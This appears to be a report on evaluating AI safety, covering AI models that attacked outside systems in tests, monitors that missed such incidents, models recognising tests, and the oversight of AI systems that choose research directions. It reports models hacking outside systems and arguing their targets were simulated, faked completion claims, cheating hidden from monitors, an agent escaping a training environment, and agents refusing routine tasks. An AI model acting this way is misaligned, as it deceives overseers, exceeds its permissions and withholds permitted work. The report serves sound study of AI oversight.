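| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The two clean records at the bottom have different explanations. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly described practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs may therefore reflect a lack of ability more than restraint, and OpenAI's more capable later models did attempt attacks.

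### Failures that monitoring misses

Records from actual operation also have gaps. After earlier incidents in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from seven months earlier. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

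Four cases in 481 million transcripts is an overall rate of about 1 in 120 million. Fewer than 2% of those transcripts showed any sign of internet access, so the total greatly overstates the exposure. In AISI's tests, where the model had internet access and a hard problem, it took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five.

Automatic monitoring may also miss such failures. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. In the replays, they counted 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about whether the developer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue.

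### Do newer models behave better, or recognise the test?

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less often, but they also mentioned much more often that they might be in a test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as a test of its behaviour 45% of the time, and the newer models did so much more often. The researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

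A clean record provides less evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Opus 5.5 had 300 runs without an attempted attack. If the runs were independent, the zero-failure bound would be about 1%, but each scenario was run three times, so they probably provide less information than 300 independent runs. If a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests, only about 30 of the 300 runs are informative about its behaviour in use, and the bound rises to about 10%. If it recognises every test, the record provides no bound. Researchers cannot solve this by discarding the runs in which a model mentions being tested, because it may recognise a test without writing this down.

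A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack when it would not attack real people, so tests can also make it look more dangerous than it is. GPT-6 Astra described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% may overstate the danger in real use. But Mythos 5 also described its targets as simulated in July, when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues add that OpenAI found models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat misconduct in tests as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

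## An AI that chooses research directions

People can usually recognise a harmful answer or an attempted attack soon after it happens, but a bad research decision is harder to recognise because its results may take years to appear and nobody sees what the rejected projects would have produced. A research chooser is an AI system that picks which research directions or experiments to pursue. Some are outcome-trained, meaning developers train them on how past research turned out rather than on experts' judgments or reasons.

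*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment in which the evaluation group METR found no evidence that four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which people also set the research agents' topics and budgets. But researchers have already built and tested many of the abilities an AI would need to choose research directions.

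### Predicting which idea will work

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and recorded which idea did better on most of the benchmarks, or standard tests. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, gave it a tool for searching earlier papers, and tested it on newer pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) did something similar with a much smaller model. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) trained models to pick which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations.

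| System | What it predicts | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs | Better benchmark results | 64.4% | Human experts, 48.9% |
| Wen and colleagues, 1,585 pairs | Better benchmark results | 77% | Untrained GPT-4.1, 51.9% |
| Mule and colleagues | Better benchmark results | 77.1% | Untrained GPT-5, 61.1% |
| Tong and colleagues | More citations | 82.7% | Untrained GPT-5.4, 81.6% |

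Five human experts judged each of the 45 pairs. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the system was right on 29, a difference that chance could plausibly produce. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 60.0%, compared with the system's 64.4%. The result on 1,585 pairs is much firmer evidence that the system learned something, but it has no human comparison. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs based on unpublished projects, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

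In both studies of benchmark results, the most accurate systems gave no reasons. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, its accuracy was only 48%. They call their system a black box and cannot rule out that it relies on irrelevant features of the text. Mule and colleagues' model lost less accuracy and was right 71.35% of the time when it explained its choices. But they trained those explanations largely on whether the resulting answer was right, so a persuasive explanation may not be the real basis of the choice.

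Tong and colleagues also used one of their citation models to train a second model that proposes research ideas. A panel of three language models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version in 81.5% of comparisons. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the figure measures only how promising other models rated them.

The 77% accuracy figure also counts every mistake equally. Choosing the slightly worse of two translation methods lowers the score as much as choosing a project that ends in disaster.

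### Designing experiments and choosing problems

AI systems have become very good at research once somebody has set the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems. Each participant designed experiments, and a separate AI agent coded and ran them. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempt, meaning it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. The 95% range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

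These problems all had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, though with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. They also noticed that the best human researchers measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that variation, a check the model Fable 5.1 rarely made.

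The evidence that AI can choose problems well is weaker. In Kanke's study, six models proposed 415 small experiments inspired by seven recent papers and ranked them. Other agents then attempted every experiment, so Kanke could see what a model would have missed by following its own ranking. The models' top choices matched the reviewers' favourite more often than a random pick would, but there was no evidence that they were better than the first experiment each model had written down.

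In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the research literature up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the published ideas only 18% as well as the human papers matched one another. In a blind review, experts rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the widest gap on expected success, and the proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. This suggests that the low match did not come from promising new ideas.

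Two other tests had similar results. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new way of training AI models. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement that human researchers had reported in a paper the models had never seen.

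### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI agents could do some of it with little human help. They assigned each of ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information, to a team of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent proposes a training method, applies it to a small model for about 30 minutes, sees the score and tries again, for up to 48 hours.

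On all ten problems, the best method also improved the score on another benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas as the agents did, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents also did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own approach, which is more relevant to an AI that chooses research directions.

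The agents therefore chose methods well, but people had chosen the problems and the benchmarks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have no score to improve when a failure is too rare or too new to have a benchmark. They also warn that the best score is "biased upwards", because it is selected from about 150 noisy attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would still be, on average, about 2.6 standard errors above the true value.

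### Two choosers with clean records

Suppose that a company is comparing two research choosers. Chooser A gains 1.0 unit per choice on average and never fails catastrophically. Chooser B gains 1.2 units, but each of its choices has a 1 in 2,000 chance of losing 10,000 units. B's expected value per choice is

1.2 − 10,000/2,000 = −3.8.

The company does not know about the possible loss. It lets each system make 500 choices, and the chance that B gets through them without the loss is

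(1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

| | Chooser A | Chooser B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from an ordinary choice | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Total after 500 clean choices | 500 | 600 |
| True expected value per choice | 1.0 | −3.8 |

B looks 20% better. If single results have a standard deviation of one unit, the gap between the two averages is about 3.2 standard errors, which most researchers would accept as conclusive. But the data include only ordinary choices, so this shows only that B does better on those.

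By the zero-failure bound, ruling out a failure rate as high as B's at 95% confidence takes about 6,000 clean choices, 12 times as many as the company has seen. Even that would not show that B is better than A, because B is better only if its extra gain of 0.2 exceeds its expected loss, which requires a failure rate below 0.2/10,000, or 1 in 50,000. Showing this from a clean record alone takes about 150,000 choices.

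A company that suspected the danger could do better with Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with a 10% belief that B has the dangerous flaw and otherwise considers B harmless. After 500 clean choices, that belief falls only to 8%, and B's expected value is 1.2 − 0.08 × 5, or 0.8 units per choice. The company should still choose A and switch to B only after about 1,960 clean choices, a figure that depends heavily on the initial 10%.

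### When the best record wins

Developers rarely compare just two systems. They train many versions and keep the one with the best results, which makes the problem considerably worse.

Suppose a company trains 100 choosers, 98 like A and two like B. After 500 choices each, the chance that at least one of the two dangerous systems still has a clean record is 1 − 0.22², or 95%. Unless luck in ordinary choices changes the order, that system will rank first, so the company has a 95% chance of selecting a dangerous system even though only 2% of the systems are dangerous. The same selection effect favoured Foster and Young's unskilled fund managers.

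Training on outcomes has a similar effect within a single system, because it strengthens whatever tendencies came before good results. During 500 clean choices, the tendency that makes B dangerous also adds 0.2 units each time, so training reinforces it. Only a disaster in the training data would weaken it.

### Why the worst choice is missing from the record

Most research choices are too small to cause a catastrophe. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods across all their runs, but an agent working on a small model for half an hour has little opportunity to do irreversible harm, so that record's exposure to catastrophe is close to zero. An AI choosing research directions in real use might face a few larger decisions among many minor ones. If three of its 500 choices could have ended in disaster, its exposure is three, and the zero-failure bound on those choices is 63%.

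Some harm appears only after the record has ended. Suppose a system makes 100 choices a year for five years, and the harm from a bad choice takes four years to become visible. Only the first 100 choices have had time to show any harm, so the upper bound on the rate of bad choices is about 3%, instead of the 0.6% that 500 choices would give if all of them had.

A dangerous choice of research direction can count as a success until the harm appears. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which developers trained a model not to express bad intentions in its written reasoning. The training hid the model's cheating but did not stop it. An AI rewarded for choosing research that reduces visible misconduct would get full credit for choosing this method. A technique that makes AI systems more capable may also raise their scores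 within days, while any new danger appears only after people start using them.

Harm can also fall outside what the developers measure. One task in Wen and colleagues' study is to predict which of two methods is better at getting past an AI model's safeguards. Researchers have good reasons to study such attacks, but the label records only which method succeeds more often, not who might use it. Citations have the same limitation, since people cite a paper whether its effects are good or bad.

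Chen and colleagues' own safeguards provide a milder example. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. Yet scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points on five of them. The methods still passed because the test was too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues disclose this and note that their check rules out a collapse but does not show that nothing has changed.

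People also tend to give a system more authority as it succeeds. Suppose its owners let it risk 10 units on each of its first 100 choices and double the limit after every 100 clean ones. After 500 clean choices, the limit rises from 160 units to 320. The next 100 choices can put more at stake than the previous 500 combined, and the record contains no choice of that size. Chen and colleagues took a similar step after working on small models. They had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on their alignment test, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released.

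A catastrophe that ends the project provides no data for the next round of training, so survivorship bias affects every track record developers can use.

### Research without safe feedback

Relying on outcomes may work especially badly in alignment research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which AI agents produce the evidence that the next, more capable agent is safe. Researchers combine this evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it.

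The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge unreliably. One example is deciding how much an honesty test reveals about behaviour in real use. Another is the research chooser's job of steering a body of research and dividing resources between directions. An agent trained on human judgments of such tasks will learn the flaws in those judgments, and its mistakes will tend to be ones that human reviewers miss.

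In most sciences, researchers correct bad judgment through repeated attempts. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. The mistake wasted time, but testing the idea was safe. Research on AI capabilities has even faster feedback, because developers can train a model, measure its score and adjust.

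Alignment researchers cannot directly test the result that matters most, because they would have to put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see whether it did. They rely instead on indirect tests, and an overly optimistic reading of those tests could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Combining many studies does not necessarily help, because their errors may not be independent. Ten papers that share one doubtful assumption can all be wrong, just as separately written programs can all fail on the same input. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse when copies of one AI model write all the papers.

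So far, this is more a prediction than a finding. Bowkis and colleagues cite many errors by current models, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, but they acknowledge that many of these are still fairly easy to catch. Their argument depends on errors becoming harder to detect as the work becomes harder to check.

### Research that experiments can check

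Carlsmith is more hopeful, largely because he separates research by how people can evaluate it. Some research aims to improve a simple number. Other research resembles ordinary physics or biology, where researchers judge an idea by its predictions and by new experiments. In what he calls conceptual research, people have no such test when they need to decide, so they can only think and argue.

He expects AI systems to automate experimental alignment research about as successfully as they automate other sciences. Researchers have better access to AI models than neuroscientists have to a brain, because they can run experiments quickly, repeat them and look inside the models. Chen and colleagues' results support this view for failures that have good benchmarks.

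Carlsmith also thinks automated experimenters could help people judge the harder conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep a recent string theory result out of a model's training data. They could then test whether physicists from other fields, who cannot judge string theory themselves, reach the right answer with the model's help. Success on many such problems would be some evidence that the same method works where nobody knows the answer.

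The two arguments overlap. Carlsmith agrees that a flaw in a safety case might allow no second attempt, and he counts safety cases and overall strategy as at least partly conceptual. Conceptual work can also help set priorities among experimental projects. An AI that chooses research directions may therefore be least reliable in its most consequential decisions, even if it runs experiments extremely well. The two arguments differ mainly on how far safe experiments on weaker systems can justify trust in stronger ones.

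### Human research directors

Human research directors have the same gap in their records. Someone who has run a laboratory for 30 years may have made only a few choices that could have ended in disaster. People are not very good at predicting ordinary results either. The experts in Wen and colleagues' study wrote a reason for every prediction, and their majority vote was still no better than guessing. A clean record that is too weak to justify giving an AI system an irreversible choice is also too weak to justify giving one to a person.

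But institutions seldom rely on a director's record alone. Directors usually have to persuade colleagues and funders, who can examine their reasons. Examining those reasons can reveal a danger that has never occurred, even if giving reasons does little to improve average accuracy. Carlsmith adds that people often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good research. Such evidence may be harder to get about an AI system.

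An AI system can also reach a rare disaster sooner because it can make choices faster. Chooser B causes one disaster per 2,000 major choices on average. A director who makes ten major choices a year would take 200 years to make that many, while an AI system that makes ten a day would take 200 days.

AIs that choose research directions may also make the same mistake everywhere at once. If 100 laboratories with different directors face a similar decision, some will probably choose differently, and an early failure at one may warn the rest. If all 100 use the same model, they may all make the same choice in the same week. Human researchers also share fashions and blind spots, so the difference is one of degree, but it could be large.

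### Small errors as warnings

An AI's small mistakes could reveal a larger danger if the same weakness causes both. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. An agent that counts a lucky score as progress on a small benchmark might do the same with a safety test before a major release. The way an agent cheats is therefore useful evidence that its success rate leaves out.

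But outcome training can weaken the connection, because it removes only the small errors that lower the score. Suppose further training eliminates some of Chooser B's ordinary mistakes, so that its usual gain rises from 1.2 to 1.3 units. Its record looks even better, but its expected value has risen only from −3.8 to −3.7. An observer who took the drop in small errors as a sign of growing safety would be wrong.

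Small errors also don't reveal dangers that have a separate cause. An AI might be careful with statistics and honest about its results, yet choose a project whose danger nobody has thought of.

### The cost of refusing good choices

Refusing to let an AI choose research directions also has risks. Carlsmith's main worry is that AI will rapidly speed up capabilities research while safety research still depends on "slow, scarce humans". In that situation, a company that keeps AI out of safety research may make a catastrophe more likely. One alternative he discusses is a long global pause, which would give people more time, but he thinks it unwise to rely on that happening.

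Requiring a sufficient record would also exclude good systems. Suppose Chooser C gains 1.2 units per choice, like B, but has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing 10,000. Its expected value is 1.1, so it is better than A. Showing this from a clean record alone would take about 150,000 choices, or 41 years at ten a day. 500 clean choices do little to distinguish C from B, since C would produce them 99.5% of the time and B 78% of the time.

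A weak record is therefore not enough reason to reject a system, nor is a clean record enough reason to trust it with everything. The harm from delay can justify accepting some risk, but only if the owners have compared the two. Carlsmith's argument is strongest for research that people can check before acting on it, because they can then gain most of the speed while still making the irreversible decisions themselves.

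### Could a research choice be irreversible?

Some people doubt that choosing a research direction could do irreversible harm. The choice only starts an investigation, and somebody still has to build, publish or deploy the result. Carlsmith notes that when errors spoil a training run in capabilities research, the team can try again. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about how dangerous a misaligned superintelligence would be.

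The doubt is reasonable for most research. Even the aether theory, which misled physicists for decades, did no permanent damage to the field. But a laboratory cannot take back a published method from everyone who has read it, and a later safety test cannot catch an error in the test itself.

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine has this weakness at every stage, because each generation of AI agents helps to assess the next. If each assessment has a 1% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such error over ten generations is about 10%. A system that wrongly passes then helps to assess its successor.

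Whether a research choice is irreversible therefore depends largely on who makes the decisions that follow it. An AI that suggests experiments to a human team has little power to do permanent harm. The same system would be far more dangerous if it also designed the safety tests and approved the release.

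## Evidence and limits that do not depend on the record

Chooser B's owners would need about 6,000 clean choices to rule out a flaw like B's from the record alone. They could find the flaw much sooner by testing B with dangerous proposals.

### Planting dangerous proposals

In this kind of test, overseers mix ordinary proposals with some that experts already know to be dangerous, and count how often the chooser picks the dangerous ones. The chooser faces dangerous proposals more often in these tests than in real use. Suppose one in 200 of B's real choices includes a dangerous proposal and B picks it one time in ten, which gives B's 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster per choice. If every test includes a dangerous proposal, B has a 95% chance of picking at least one within 29 tests.

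*SafeScientist* (2025) introduced a set of 240 dangerous research tasks, spread evenly over six fields from physics to medicine. AI models searched for plausible high-risk tasks, and people checked the sources. *SciTrace* (2026), which uses the same set, lists four types of risk: malice, concealed harm, unintended consequences and dangerous sequences of steps. Unintended consequences probably matter most for a research chooser, because its owners usually don't intend harm.

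A chooser that rejected everything would score perfectly on such a test, so testers also need harmless proposals that closely resemble the dangerous ones. *RefusalBench* (2026) keeps the framing of a biological research request constant and changes only the biological target and its risk class. Its score, Youden's J, is the share of dangerous requests a model refuses minus the share of harmless requests it refuses. A model that refuses 60% of each kind gets a zero.

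Current systems often fail to distinguish hazardous tasks from routine ones. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The systems refused between 1% and 62% of 46 tasks that concealed a biological hazard, and between 7% and 74% of 61 routine tasks. Many refused routine tasks about as often as hazardous ones, or more often. Most refusals came from the provider's filters, which act before the agent starts reasoning, so these refusals show little about the agent's own judgment.

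Testers also have to examine the chooser in the form its owners will use. In *SciHazard* (2026), OpenAI's o3 refused 82.2% of requests as an ordinary model but 45.0% as a research agent. The two ordinary models that refused most often also gave the most harmful answers when they did answer. Testers therefore have to measure how much harm each dangerous pick could do, as well as count the picks.

These benchmarks mostly test how a system handles tasks it is given. To test a chooser, experts would have to write sets of rival projects in which the dangerous one looks the most promising, since otherwise the chooser might reject it for reasons unrelated to the danger. Writing these sets takes time, and they have to be kept secret because they contain dangerous ideas. The test also fails if the chooser recognises that it is being tested, as some of the models in AISI's replays probably did, and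 it cannot include dangers that nobody has thought of. If a chooser avoids the dangerous proposal in all of 300 independent tests, the zero-failure bound on its failure rate is 1%, but only for proposals like those in the tests.

### What near misses add

Overseers can get further evidence from real work by logging near misses, such as a dangerous proposal that the chooser ranked second or a project that a person had to stop. They have to decide in advance what counts as a near miss and investigate the cause of each one.

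Logging near misses takes few resources, and past cases suggest that it can work. The Space Shuttle's eroded seals and XIV's evening losses each came from the mechanism that later caused the disaster. Near misses have also influenced AI policy. In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. The companies agreed that their models should not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways, after three of them had disclosed such incidents (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

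Near misses, however, do little to lower the statistical limit on the risk. Suppose that 500 choices produced ten near misses and no disaster. Because none of the ten became a disaster, we can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a near miss becoming one is at most 26%. Multiplying this by the near-miss rate of 2% gives a limit of about 0.5% per choice, barely lower than the 0.6% from the 500 clean choices alone. A log of near misses is useful mainly because engineers can use it to find and fix their causes.

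A log is reliable only if the people who keep it are honest. Allianz's managers halved the figure for the loss on their worst day before showing it to an investor. Some disasters also happen without earlier near misses, so an empty log is weak evidence of safety.

### Why good reasons can be wrong

Overseers can require the chooser to write down its reasons before work begins, then have people who took no part in the choice review them. These reviewers can check the factual claims, look for missing alternatives and ask how the project might do harm. Similarly, anyone who checked LJM's option positions could see a risk that its returns did not show.

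But an AI can learn to write convincing reasons for bad choices. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of flawed arguments. If an AI produces 20 flawed arguments for the same bad project, and reviewers judge each independently, the chance that at least one gets past them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Training on human approval has a similar effect, because it rewards the arguments that reviewers accept.

Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes that human reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a file used to test another model for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to that model. AI can also produce more research than people have time to read carefully, or arguments that they cannot follow. Bowkis and colleagues also cite a simpler case, in which OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed an impossible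 coding task in 29% of samples.

Requiring reasons can also remove the choices that made the system valuable. Wen and colleagues' most accurate predictor gave no reasons, and the version that wrote out its reasoning did no better than guessing. Suppose B gains 0.2 units more than A because, in one choice out of five, it disagrees with the experts and gains an extra unit. If reviewers reject every choice they cannot understand, they will probably reject these choices, and B's usual gain will fall from 1.2 to 1.0, the same as A's, while the company pays for both B and a panel of reviewers.

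A better rule is to have reviewers look for harm without requiring them to agree that the project is promising. They would block a project if they could describe a plausible way for it to cause serious harm, and allow one that puzzled them but seemed harmless. This preserves more of the chooser's advantage, although it still won't stop projects whose dangers the reviewers cannot see.

Overseers can measure how many errors reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an AI hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. If the second team misses 30 of 100 planted errors, the overseers at least know that review misses many errors of that kind.

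### Forecasts from people who did not choose

Before a project starts, people or models that did not choose it can also estimate the probability of specific harms by a specific date. Peso futures in 1976 are some evidence that outside forecasts can reveal a risk missing from the record, but the traders had money at stake and could observe the central bank's reserves.

It is hard to tell who is good at forecasting rare disasters. If one forecaster gives each project a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and another gives 1 in 100,000, then 100 projects will probably pass without a disaster whichever is right. Overseers can score forecasters on common, minor harms instead, but forecasters who predict those well may not predict rare disasters well.

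Adding forecasters helps only if they make different mistakes, just as adding safeguards helps only if they fail in different cases. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures always coincide, that rises to 10%, the same as for a single safeguard. If even one danger in 100 is of a kind that defeats every safeguard, they fail together at least 1% of the time, 100 million times as often as if their failures were independent.

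Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a less reliable safeguard with different weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the other safeguards. By the same reasoning, a panel that includes a biologist, a security specialist and a model from another developer may be more useful than ten copies of the best forecaster. Its members may still share an assumption that nobody in the field has questioned.

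### Sorting choices by whether they can be undone

Because each of these checks can miss a danger, owners also need to limit what the chooser may decide. The most useful limit is to rely on its record only for choices that can be reversed. For example, a team can delete a small model trained on an isolated computer, but it cannot recall a published method. Before each choice, somebody estimates the worst plausible result, how long it would take to notice, and whether anyone could then undo it.

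Suppose that three choices out of 500 are irreversible, and that the sorters identify all three but also wrongly flag 5% of the others. People then review only about 28 choices and let the chooser make the other 472 because of its record. Review delays the 28, and the reviewers may reject some good projects.

It is unclear how accurately people can sort research choices into reversible and irreversible ones. If they miss one irreversible choice in ten, about a tenth of the original danger remains, and a clean record will not show which choices they missed. Choices whose harm takes years to appear are especially easy to misclassify, because a method that a laboratory could have abandoned in its first month may be widely used by the time anyone finds the flaw. A series of reversible steps can also add up to an irreversible result, so someone has to review the whole programme periodically. The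 chooser should not do the sorting itself, because the same error that makes it misjudge a project could also make the project look reversible.

### A cap on losses

Chooser B shows how much difference a cap can make. If L is the most that one choice can lose, and the cap does not change B's ordinary gain, B's expected value per choice is

1.2 − L/2,000.

| Largest possible loss | Expected value of B | Expected value of A |
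|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (no cap) | −3.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 1.0 |

With any cap below 400 units, B becomes the better choice even though it fails as often as before.

In practice, a cap rules out some good projects and shrinks others. Suppose a cap of 100 lowers B's ordinary gain from 1.2 to 1.1 units. If B is dangerous, the cap raises its expected value from −3.8 to 1.05. If B is safe, the company gives up 0.1 units per choice, or 50 units over 500 choices, for protection it did not need.

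If the company thinks the probability that B is dangerous is q, B is worth 1.2 − 5q without the cap and 1.1 − 0.05q with it, so the cap is worth using whenever q is above about 2%. A company that starts with q at 10% can use the capped B from the first choice, with an expected value of about 1.1. Without a cap, it would have to stay with A until B had made about 1,960 clean choices.

The cap has to limit harm, not just spending, because a cheap experiment can have enormous consequences. In Lo's example, a contract capped what the fund could owe. Research has few equivalents, but restricting work to small, isolated models and delaying publication limit how far a mistake can spread. Owners also need to cap the total loss across laboratories, because 100 laboratories that share a chooser could each lose 100 units on the same mistake.

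### Widening authority in stages

Owners who want more from the chooser can raise the cap as clean choices accumulate. The zero-failure bound gives a rough ceiling. After n clean choices, the failure rate could still be about 3/n, so the expected loss stays below the usual gain g only if

L < n × g/3.

For a gain of 1.2 units, 500 clean choices support a cap on losses of 200 units, and 1,000 support a cap of 400. An owner who started with a cap of 10 and doubled it after every 100 clean choices would be allowing losses of more than 10,000 after 1,000 choices. Under the formula, a cap of 10,000 requires 25,000 clean choices, which would take almost seven years at ten a day.

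The formula assumes that the chooser fails as often on large projects as on small ones, and that the same failure could have appeared in the small ones with less harm. If the cap kept the dangerous kind of project out, the clean choices made under it did not test the chooser against that danger. Each stage therefore needs its own tests with planted proposals, and a serious near miss should reduce the chooser's authority until someone finds the cause. Irreversible choices with no reliable cap should stay outside the scheme, however long the record is.

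### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Bowkis and colleagues, an early assessment of an AI research agent might contain many experiments in which the agent behaves well in varied situations, with supporting evidence from its internal activity. People would judge how well the experiments represent real use. Bowkis and colleagues cite the survey of research staff in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 as an example of a less formal assessment.

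Writing a safety case for a research chooser would force its owners to state the assumptions behind relying on its track record, such as that future projects will resemble past ones. A reviewer might notice that nobody had tested the chooser on dangerous proposals or estimated the largest possible loss. But if the case covers only the chooser, reviewing it will not reveal a harmful project that the chooser picks after approval. Owners would need a separate case for each irreversible project.

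Pieces of evidence can also share a hidden flaw. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a safety engineering technique that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. The technique can correct for ten studies that all use the same method, but only if someone has noticed the shared method.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The White House accord adds outside checks to the companies' own. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to verify them, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The controls should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, during training and deployment.

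SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have each committed to form their safety teams, hire their auditors and announce timetables for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board review by the same date. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

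An auditor with access to internal records could find that staff had left near misses out of a log, or that a chooser was approving projects above its cap. Allianz's investors needed someone to compare the original risk reports with the versions they received. The auditor could also ask why a company had no controls on AI research decisions.

An auditor would find it harder to catch a dangerous project that passed every control, because the auditor assesses the controls, not whether each research direction is wise. The biological controls might cover a project involving a dangerous virus, but a flawed method for testing honesty might not fall under any control. Each company also hires its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason not to offend it.

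### Limits on capability steps

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November 2026 a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal does not specify where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI says that pausing training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training environment, came "at a real competitive cost".

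OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. If the model gives the actual next words probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n).

A model that gives every actual next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. Better predictors have lower perplexity.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed work on shared measures. Kaplan calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Companies could also game it, and a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

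There is some evidence about how much the measure leaves out. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that publicly downloadable models of a given perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best such models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

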